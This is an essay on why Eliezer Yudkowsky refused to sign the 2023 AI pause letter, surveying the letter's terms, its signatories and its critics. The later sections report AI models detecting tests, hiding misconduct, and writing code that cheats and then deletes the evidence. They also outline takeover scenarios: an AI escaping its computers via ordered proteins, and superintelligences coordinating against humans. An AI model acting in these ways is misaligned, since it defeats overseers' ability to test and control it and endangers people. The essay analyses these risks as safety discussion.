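# Eliezer Yudkowsky's refusal to sign the 2023 AI pause letter, and the difference between a pause and a shutdown

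## What did the 2023 letter ask for?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, published the letter, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, did not sign. On the day the letter became public, he argued in TIME that the signatories were asking for far too little.

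His dispute with them is about two kinds of halt, a pause and a shutdown. A pause stops some AI training until a set date or until some stated work is finished. A shutdown, which Yudkowsky demanded, stops large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and closes the large computing clusters. A halt's release condition is what must happen before anyone lifts it, such as a date passing, a safety standard being met, or scientists reaching a consensus.

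### GPT-4 and the people involved

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, according to *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of the technology behind ChatGPT. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%.

Developers make a model like this in a training run, the computation that turns data into a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual two stages. First the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of internet text. Then the developers fine-tune it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, an algorithm that shifts the model towards outputs that human raters prefer. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper that followed the letter in April, reports that a frontier run takes thousands of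 specialised chips and lasts months. Researchers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it to the public. That was longer than the minimum pause FLI asked for. Because FLI asked for a pause in training, on a literal reading a laboratory that had already trained a stronger model could have released it during the pause.

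FLI has been active since 2014. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told the US Senate that it does policy research, advocacy, grant-making and educational work, and that in 2017 it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for governing AI.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had decided that the real task was alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Alignment is hardest for a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. MIRI's leaders grew pessimistic about solving that problem in time and began to change course in 2020. They now hold that the only reasonable response is to stop AI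 development until someone has solved alignment. Yudkowsky's core worry, as he put it in TIME, is that if the first attempt at superintelligence fails, nobody will be left alive to learn from it. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, did sign the letter.

### Two dates and a messy list of names

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

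The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became news on 29 March. Kahn (2023) reported it for Fortune that morning in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The same day, a contributor to the technology news site Slashdot posted *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down*, a summary of Yudkowsky's essay that dates the letter to "earlier today". Both dates are still used. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* says FLI published the letter on 22 March, and FLI also counts the letter's six months from that date.

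FLI had sent the letter out under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early, and people began entering other people's names in the form. Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both appeared near the top of the list. Altman's signature implied that he wanted his own company to stop work. FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirmed to Gorrell that both signatures were fake, but Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that Altman's name had come back, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Readers of *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, found Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who hadn't signed, and a Xi Jinping from the "Poeple's Republic of China".

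The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped displaying new names until its vetting caught up. Its page on signature checks now describes email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and a human reviewer for its open letters. The forged signatures cast little doubt on the prominent names, because FLI directly verified those near the top of the list, but they are a reason not to rely on the total number of signatures.

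The reported signature totals are odd because they fall before rising again. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000 signers on 31 March, two days after the letter became public. The policy paper, which FLI last revised on 19 April, gives a figure of over 20,000, and a PDF of the letter from 5 May has 27,565. Presumably the first figure covered all submitted signatures and the later ones only those that survived vetting, though that is a guess. In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) again gave the total as "more than 30,000". A copy of the institute's letter page from August 2026 has 31,810.

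### The request and its terms

Before making their request, the drafters stated the principle that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. They then quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increase compute. "That point is now," the drafters replied. FLI was asking for more than OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI had talked about slowing the growth of compute, whereas a pause would have stopped that growth at the frontier.

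The letter gives no way to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", as Kahn noted on the day of its release. Two days later, FLI proposed a measure in its FAQ. It wrote that most researchers accept training compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. FLI gave no number, and choosing one would have been difficult because OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took. In *Policymaking in the Pause*, FLI relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took roughly 700% more compute than the next closest model, Minerva, and 7,000% more than GPT-3.

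On those figures, a developer at Minerva's level could have multiplied its training compute about eightfold during the pause without reaching the limit. The request therefore applied to OpenAI and whoever was about to overtake it, "a very small pool of actors" in FLI's words. One commenter on LessWrong objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 worked, so nobody could tell what would exceed it. A compute limit answers part of that objection, since an inspector can count operations without understanding the model. But FLI expected better algorithms to reduce the resources that training needs, so a fixed FLOP limit would permit stronger models over time. This is probably tolerable over six months but becomes a serious problem over a long halt.

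FLI also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". It named neither the verifier nor the actors. The policy paper gives a fair idea of what real verification would take:

- Governments would monitor the use of compute at data centres on their territory.
- Regulation of the chip supply chain would ensure that firmware could alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs.
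- Large suppliers of chips and cloud computing would have to check who their customers are.

In April 2023 governments had yet to build most of this. The United States required export licences for advanced chips bound for certain destinations, which gave officials little information about chips accumulating at home, and Chinese companies had got around the rules by renting compute from cloud providers. FLI wanted governments to set up tracking of large pools of compute during the pause, but a verifiable pause needs that tracking from the first day. A pause that began that spring would have depended mostly on the companies' public promises. FLI thought these promises were worth having because it believed the companies would themselves like a pause and kept training because of competitive pressure.

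If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", which would make the pause compulsory. The drafters gave this moratorium one sentence and did not specify which governments should impose it, under what law or with what penalties. FLI responded to the worry that other countries would use the time to catch up by saying that six months is too short for that. This answer is reasonable for a six-month pause but gets weaker the longer a halt lasts.

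Most AI work would have continued. FLI's letter asked developers to step back from the race towards ever-larger and less predictable models, not to pause AI development in general. Developers could keep improving existing systems, and the letter urged them to make those systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, among other things. Existing products could stay on the market.

During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write a shared set of safety protocols, audited and overseen by outside experts. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase borrowed from criminal trials. In a footnote, the drafters claimed ample legal precedent for this and cited the OECD AI Principles, which say that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". The OECD standard is much lower because it allows risks that are considered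 reasonable, such as those of driving a family car.

A commenter on LessWrong doubted that any audit or protocol could prove future AIs safe to the letter's standard. The discussion then turned to what would happen if the companies agreed on some protocols anyway and announced that these met the standard. A signatory who objected that no such protocols existed would have to explain why they had signed a letter asking for them within six months.

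Finally, the letter asked AI developers and policymakers to "dramatically accelerate" their joint work on governance. At a minimum, this meant new regulatory authorities for AI, oversight of highly capable systems and large pools of compute, watermarking to distinguish real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

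*Policymaking in the Pause* has a revised list of seven recommendations, some of them specific. Accredited third parties would certify high-risk systems before deployment. Nobody would get access to large amounts of AI compute without first completing a risk assessment. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for the harm those systems cause, so victims would not have to prove negligence. If governments set up national AI laboratories, at least 25% of the resources would go to technical safety projects. FLI justified this funding by estimating that the world had about 100 full-time AI safety researchers, which it admitted was probably a lower bound, compared with nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022. The paper makes no separate recommendation on the institutions for coping with economic and political disruption.

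### What FLI thought six months were for

FLI wrote in the FAQ that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and it acknowledged in the policy paper that its recommendations might not be fully achievable in that time. Its narrower "central hope" for the pause was that companies racing each other would stop and work out together how to proceed more safely. FLI also said the pause would help channel political will and, in the policy paper, that it would "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. Akhil told subscribers, more loosely, that societies need time to adapt.

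FLI modeled the pause on the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from different organisms. Scientists had already halted some experiments over safety fears. At the conference, they and government experts prohibited certain experiments and designed rules for doing the research safely. Biotechnology went on to make huge progress. The conference is an encouraging precedent for a short pause that ends in agreed rules, but the parallel is loose because the biologists of 1975 were mostly not racing each other to sell a product.

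The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, understood the six months differently, as time for research on safety and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) to catch up. The letter partly supports this reading, since its drafters did want research redirected toward those areas. But FLI put coordination and regulation first in its explanations, and never claimed that researchers could solve alignment by the autumn.

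The clause on protocols is hard to reconcile with this modesty. Making the next generation of models safe beyond a reasonable doubt would require knowing how to align them, and six months looks wildly optimistic for that. If FLI meant something closer to good industrial practice, "beyond a reasonable doubt" was far too strong a phrase.

### Month seven

FLI described the end of the pause in three different ways within a month. The letter asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" and did not say what would come after. The FAQ asked for a pause "for 6 months", without the "at least". *Policymaking in the Pause* asked for the pause to last until the laboratories had protocols in place to ensure their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

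A six-month pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything, while a pause that lasts until the protocols exist ends only when a safety standard is met, which could take decades if the standard is as hard to meet as the phrase implies. The second policy would bring FLI much closer to Yudkowsky than the six-month figure suggests, although FLI never asked anyone to close computing clusters and exempted training up to GPT-4's level. FLI also didn't settle who would judge whether the protocols were good enough to restart training. The laboratories would help to write them and would have strong commercial reasons to approve them.

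The ambiguity made the letter easier for some people to sign. On LessWrong, another reader answered the worry about missing protocols by pointing to the words "at least". The reader argued that someone who thought no adequate protocols existed could still sign and treat the letter as support for an indefinite pause. The sceptic conceded that he had misread it. If someone deciding whether to sign could miss those two words, plenty of newspaper readers must have missed them too.

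In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a statement under a headline in which the pause letter "expires". It counted the six months from 22 March, although no pause had begun.

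## What did the people who signed want, and why did others decline?

Aaronson guessed that many of the signatories "probably agree with each other about little else". They also disagreed about much of what the letter said. Some feared that humans would permanently lose control of AI, while others were more worried about propaganda or jobs. Several signed although they thought a six-month pause was unrealistic or even mistaken.

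### What early signatories told two students

The best evidence on the less famous signatories comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper by two computer science students at MIT. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, since email from an MIT address would at least reach their inboxes. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Anyone who couldn't spare half an hour to talk could fill in an online form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

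This is a student paper, written for a course without peer review, and its authors admit to a tiny sample and "unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of their emails produced a contribution. Everyone in the sample signed early, and FLI had personally approached hundreds of the early signatories before publication. People who signed after seeing the news may have been much more frightened, or much less. The students also say the letter had over 50,000 signatures, far more than any total FLI has given. But they let each interviewee read and approve their part of the paper, so the individual statements are more reliable than the proportions.

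Almost none of these people signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't think anyone who signed expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

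They signed mostly for the publicity. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would, and he wanted to get their attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy with the public attention even if the moratorium failed. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. He believed they had slowed down a little, though he granted that nobody could know. Perilli doubted it, because he thought people who believe they are about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches humans in all areas) won't let a group of researchers get in their way.

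Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter warn about. The quoted words come from one anonymous respondent, and the students don't say how large the majority was. Neither of their forms asked directly about extinction. The closest question was whether unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than malicious use. The finding is probably right, since so many interviewees talked about other things, but it can't be turned into a percentage.

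Most of the interviewees brought up job losses. They also talked about convincing falsehoods, better phishing emails, cloned voices in fake kidnapping calls, and people who grow attached to chatbots. Some objected to the power of a handful of companies, or to the low pay of the workers who label training data. Very few mentioned the environment. Nearly all of these concerns rested on the complaint that developers were releasing systems they couldn't explain, which Winfield called "bad engineering".

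One of them, Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, did come close to Yudkowsky's central worry. He pointed out that software makers normally release a product, watch what goes wrong and revise it. With AI, he thought, people might get only one chance.

### Five prominent signatories

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the researchers FLI consulted on the text, soon published his reasons for signing in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. Since then, machines had become able to pass the Turing test by seeming human in conversation, and ChatGPT had sharpened commercial competition so much that companies might abandon their habits of transparency and open science. He stressed the dangers of political disinformation and the concentration of power in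 a few people, companies or countries. He also thought that somebody might one day build autonomous systems that work against human goals, and that researchers should study this. But he said he did not agree with much of the writing on existential risk, and he didn't want distant, uncertain risks to crowd out harm to people alive now.

Bengio called the hope of persuading the companies "slim", but he suspected that many people inside them wanted regulation because the least cautious firms had gained an advantage. He wanted the letter to lead to a public debate, then national rules, and eventually a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from the Quebec institute he founded, quotes him telling reporters that six months would not be enough, "but we have to start somewhere". He expected more ambitious proposals to follow,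 and according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, he later backed a ban on developing superintelligence.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, feared losing control of AI. Struckman and Kupiec retell his story of asking Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who knew GPT-4 well, whether the model had developed internal goals and was acting on them. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." Russell explained the letter in The Guardian on 2 April. CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a summary by his research centre, gives his conclusion that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks.

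By May, Stuart Russell was going well beyond a six-month pause. LBC, a British radio station, reported him saying that anyone who couldn't explain how to keep power over more powerful entities forever should "stop doing the research". Under that condition, research could resume once the problem of control was solved, rather than on a set date, which is very close to Yudkowsky's condition. In *Stuart Russell*, a TIME profile from later that year, he credited the letter and similar warnings with making governments more receptive.

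Max Tegmark, FLI's president, also believed that AI threatened humanity's existence, and he blamed the race between developers. In an April interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he attributed the race to Moloch, a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* who stands for pressures that drive people towards outcomes none of them chose. If he is right, a company that stops alone loses ground, but a pause that binds all the companies at once would avoid this. The letter's demand that the pause include "all key actors" fits this view.

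Yet Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He said they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He could sincerely ask for a pause without expecting to get one. But if competition leaves companies so little choice, the appeal to their goodwill was the weakest part of the plan, and the part that mattered was the government moratorium, which the drafters covered in a single sentence.

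The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed even though he thought large language models like GPT-4 were unreliable and nowhere near AGI. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as long-term ones. He himself feared that irresponsible companies were rolling out a flawed technology so quickly that it could "rip apart our social fabric". He saw the pause as a brief stop to one project with known risks and no known solutions, and he reminded critics that the letter called for more research.

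Two months later, a group of business leaders and specialists issued a shorter statement about "the risk of extinction" from AI. Sam Altman signed that one. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that Marcus didn't. Their choices suggest that support for a pause is a poor measure of how much somebody fears extinction.

Elon Musk's reasons are much harder to determine. He endorsed the letter's account of an out-of-control race, but what he personally hoped to get from a six-month pause is guesswork. His funding of FLI attracted more comment. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as a major donor to FLI, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put its 2021 contribution at about $4.2 million, the largest on FLI's list. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and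 left on poor terms in 2018.

Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause would mainly hit OpenAI while other companies, many of them employers of signatories, caught up. He was right about the effect, but that does not show that the signatories meant to hold OpenAI back. By FLI's account, Musk would have seen the text only when the institute asked him to sign. Bengio and Vardi had no obvious stake in OpenAI losing half a year. Musk endorsed another call to slow down in September 2026, according to The Indian Express, which fits sincere worry and commercial interest equally well.

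### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models. The four responded in a statement published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), a research institute. They welcomed the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but dismissed much of the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype".

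They particularly disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds". They argued that people who imagine a mind behind the text trust it too readily and blame the software for things its makers did. They traced the phrase to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores harm already under way, including companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

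They wanted regulation instead of a pause. Companies would have to make clear when media is synthetic, disclose their training data and model architectures, and answer for what their systems produce. The authors agreed with FLI that these decisions should not be left to unelected technology leaders, but they didn't want to leave them to academics with Silicon Valley funding either. They wanted a say for the people affected by AI systems, such as artists whose work companies had taken, gig workers, and migrants who face automated border checks. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

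The reply goes too far when it claims that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms. The letter asked for liability when AI causes harm and for the watermarks that its critics praised. The critics also had more in common with the signatories than their tone suggests. Concentrated power was one of Bengio's main fears. Winfield was furious that Kenyan content moderators watched traumatic material for Meta without psychological support, and the reply mentions workers in the same position. The two sides disagreed about whether the publicity was worth the talk of digital minds. Winfield wanted the attention, but Bender and her co-authors thought that this kind of attention did damage because it let the companies escape accountability for their present conduct.

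Their better argument is that a pause was the wrong remedy. They denied that AI development follows a fixed course and that people can control only its speed. Companies decide what to build, mostly for profit, and regulation can change those decisions. A six-month pause would have left every existing product on sale, with the same companies in charge and the same people labelling the data. They would presumably have objected even more strongly to Yudkowsky's case, which depends entirely on a danger they called imaginary.

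### The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, nor Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the letter, though Altman's name was forged on the list. Amodei explained his objection three and a half years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower AI development now. He writes that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that period couldn't coherently carry out tasks in the world on their own, and they weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He says that slowing down to work on their alignment felt like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers the models of 2026 far more useful to study, and thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

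This is a decent argument against a pause meant for alignment research, which is how Aaronson understood the letter. It is weaker against the pause FLI had in mind, which was mainly meant to give companies time to coordinate and governments time to start regulating. A legislature can set up a regulator without first seeing a deceptive model. Bengio's fear of disinformation doesn't depend on autonomous agents either, since a person with bad intentions could spread it using a fluent chatbot. Amodei himself now lists more time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and that time would have been useful in 2023 too. His reasoning also has an uncomfortable implication, because waiting for models that teach researchers more means waiting for models that can do more damage.

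Amodei is explaining an old decision with hindsight, and he runs a company that had a commercial interest in continuing. He has argued elsewhere that a pause is impossible, because geopolitical adversaries would keep building and enormous financial pressure works against even slight restraint. This is a different objection, which would apply however capable the models were.

Altman's reasons are less well documented. The Indian Express reports that he, Amodei and other technology leaders did not sign because it was still comparatively early days, but it supports this only with Amodei's words. The explanation fits OpenAI's "at some point" statement, since Altman presumably thought that point had not arrived. In 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call.

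### People who liked the pause but not the letter

Some of those who declined thought a pause was a good idea. In the LessWrong discussion *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, the reader who doubted that any protocol could meet the letter's standard said he would sign a narrower letter that asked only for the six months. After others pointed out the words "at least", his remaining objection was mostly about government.

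He expected officials with vague but significant powers over AI to use them corruptly or indiscriminately. He thought almost nobody in government understood how the systems worked or why they might be dangerous, and if forced to choose, he would take competent leaders over elected ones. Another reader replied that at least a few important people in the US government had by then taken a course on the subject. The sceptic thought it over overnight and still didn't sign. His case would have been stronger if he had explained how the laboratories could keep to a pause without government backing, given how hard they were competing.

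Another commenter opposed the pause itself because each six months would mean losing the benefits of better models and part of the lead over less ethical competitors. Someone replied that the lead would narrow only if competitors were free to carry on, and that enforcement looked feasible while so few organisations could manage a training run of this size. The first commenter asked how anyone would enforce a pause against a foreign government. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who considered the stakes "unfathomable" was unsure that six months would help and preferred to require outside audits for dangerous capabilities before each new generation of models.

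Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, opposed the letter from the start. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he still calls it a mistake and an example of overreach by his own side of the debate.

The letter called for new regulators and, as a fallback, a government moratorium. Yudkowsky's shutdown would rely on state power everywhere for as long as it lasted, so distrust of government was not his reason for refusing to sign. Anyone who declined to sign the letter because it relied too much on governments would have liked his alternative far less.

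### What the signatories agreed on

All the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec thought AI was developing too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market. They differed widely on remedies. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to inspect the data and methods behind new models, but he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, favoured strong rules for industry that would leave research alone. Vardi and Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist, raised the possibility of controls as tight as those on nuclear and biological weapons, though with different degrees of certainty.

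James Koppel, who trains software engineers, went furthest. He thought that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build one. This is a halt with no end date, but it is milder than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require anyone to close a computing cluster. Koppel and Nate Soares of MIRI both signed anyway, and Koppel said he would do a lot to get one more person to take the risk seriously.

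Most of the others wanted much less. On whether to stop developing AI altogether, Bengio pointed out that the letter covered only systems that did not exist yet. He accepted "a certain slowdown" in technological progress and compared the rules he had in mind to those for cars, drugs and aircraft, which companies still make.

One idea in the letter could justify more than a pause. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter's statement that confidence in a system's safety must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Applied strictly to superintelligence, this would require overwhelming evidence of safety before anyone could build it, and in 2023 nobody had such evidence. Russell and Koppel reasoned in roughly this way. But all the students' respondents were also hopeful about some part of AI, such as drug discovery or better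 access to education, and most wanted the field to continue more slowly and under public rules.

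## Why did Yudkowsky refuse to sign?

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to deal with it. He began his essay in TIME by conceding that the six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium", and he said he respected everyone who had signed.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalls that TIME gave him one day to write the piece so that it would be topical. His opinions were much older. A year earlier, in a post about "death with dignity", he had more or less given up on humanity's chances. But by March 2023, friends were telling him that people outside the AI industry often responded to the risk of extinction by suggesting that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He found this saner than anything he'd heard from the industry in twenty years, and it gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

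### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky didn't number his points, and he mixed them with asides about machine consciousness and the chief executive of Microsoft. Put in order, his argument goes like this:

1. The danger begins when AI becomes smarter than humans. The letter's concern, "human-competitive" AI, is not the key issue.
2. Nobody can work out in advance where the critical thresholds are, and a laboratory might cross one without noticing.
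3. If somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.
4. Nobody gets a second try, because nobody survives the first failure.
5. Making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years, about half the time AI research needed to reach GPT-4.
6. Nobody has a plan for survival that six more months would complete.
7. A six-month moratorium therefore doesn't solve the problem.

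His complaint that the letter understates the danger depends on claims 1 to 4. His complaint that it asks for too little also depends on claims 5 and 6, about time and planning. A person can accept either complaint without the other. Someone who expected nothing worse than mass unemployment might still think six months far too short to write good regulation. Fear of superintelligence might not stop someone from signing for six months as a first step, and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares did sign.

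### Smarter than human

MIRI's *The Problem* argues for Yudkowsky's starting point, on the grounds that AI progress doesn't stop at the human level and that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. On this view, an AI that matches a good lawyer matters mainly because superintelligence would probably follow soon.

Many signatories, and the letter's critics at DAIR, were worried about harms that an AI no smarter than a good chatbot could cause. Yudkowsky could accept all of those harms as real and keep his argument, because he was warning about human extinction, which is far worse than losing jobs. Bender and her co-authors also objected to talk of "digital minds", but his case doesn't require a mind in their sense. He wrote that the danger comes from powerful systems that search hard for whatever output will bring about a given result, whether or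 not they are conscious.

A better objection is that "soon afterwards" might mean several years. In the comments on *The Problem*, one reader asked whether the conclusion would change if researchers had three years to work on nearly human systems before those became obviously superintelligent. The reader was pessimistic that scientific breakthroughs would rescue the situation in that time, and doubted that the three years would matter much. They probably would, because working with such systems for that long would be by far the best opportunity anyone has had to study the problem. Most of the optimism about alignment in 2026 depends on having a period like that.

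### A line that nobody can see

Yudkowsky made the claim about thresholds quite cautiously. He only called it "imaginable" that a laboratory would cross a critical line without noticing.

One reason to doubt it is that AI progress has been fairly smooth. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes exponential improvement across many measures, including revenue and the length of tasks AI models can complete, as tracked by the group METR. If capabilities grow smoothly, developers should have some warning of what's coming.

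But the curve doesn't show when an AI becomes able to defeat humanity. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. If an AI does gain this advantage, he writes, people won't necessarily know.

Developers could use tests to look for the line if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Yudkowsky wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the latest models usually detect when they are being tested and may try to hide misconduct, such as by writing code that cheats and then deletes the evidence.

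Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is less worried about this. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his colleagues found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The finished model was less aware of tests and better behaved. His best guess is that test awareness accounts for only a small part of the improvement he sees in Anthropic's models, though he says he can't speak for other companies. It is encouraging that a developer can find some of this problem, but that depends on the developer looking for it and on the model not being good enough at hiding it.

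### Would it kill everyone?

Yudkowsky's central claim is about superintelligence built "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". He thought humans could in principle survive creating something smarter than themselves, but only with precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI from today's "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers".

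His reasoning has two parts. First, he argues that an AI built this way wouldn't do what people want, and wouldn't care about them or about sentient life in general. Developers might in principle be able to instil such caring, but nobody knows how. An AI without it would have no reason to hate people, but it would have other uses for the atoms they are made of.

Second, Yudkowsky expected humans to lose. He compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, and to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. He thought a clever enough AI would quickly escape its computers. He suggested it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then use the proteins to build artificial life forms.

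These comparisons address only the second part. The chess comparison starts with a child who has agreed to play against Stockfish, so it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be an opponent at all. To argue that it would be, Yudkowsky relied on the claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care, which a magazine essay could not prove.

He and Soares had far more room to make their case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare's review found the central thesis still unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

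Carlsmith has examined the middle question. He thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI can ever take over the world, by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist it. But only other powerful AIs may be able to restrain a superhuman AI, and those AIs might then join forces. If development continues unabated, he thinks some group of AIs will probably be able to take over eventually by coordinating.

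Yudkowsky is harsher about plans of this kind. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he argues that several superintelligences would negotiate a deal among themselves, which would leave humans out if none of the systems had been aligned. Having many AIs helps against a single rogue system, but much less if they all share the same fault.

### How sure is everyone else?

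Yudkowsky wrote that "many researchers steeped in these issues" shared his expectation that everyone would die. Futurism noted that he backed his warning with an expert survey in which some respondents were deeply concerned about existential risk. But someone can be deeply concerned without thinking that extinction is the obvious outcome, and several researchers who take the risk very seriously have given much lower probabilities.

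The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom *The Problem* quotes in support of its case, once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the "doominess" of alignment itself at around 10% in an older AI Impacts interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the researcher Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

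The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. Hinton's 10% covers two decades and includes the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence. Greenblatt's 7% is conditional on the world making a serious effort. Yudkowsky assumed that somebody builds one soon, with methods like today's. Some people who gave low estimates might give much higher ones if they answered his question.

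That doesn't remove the whole disagreement, because Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much researchers can learn in time. It's hard to see how the essay could justify near-certainty against him.

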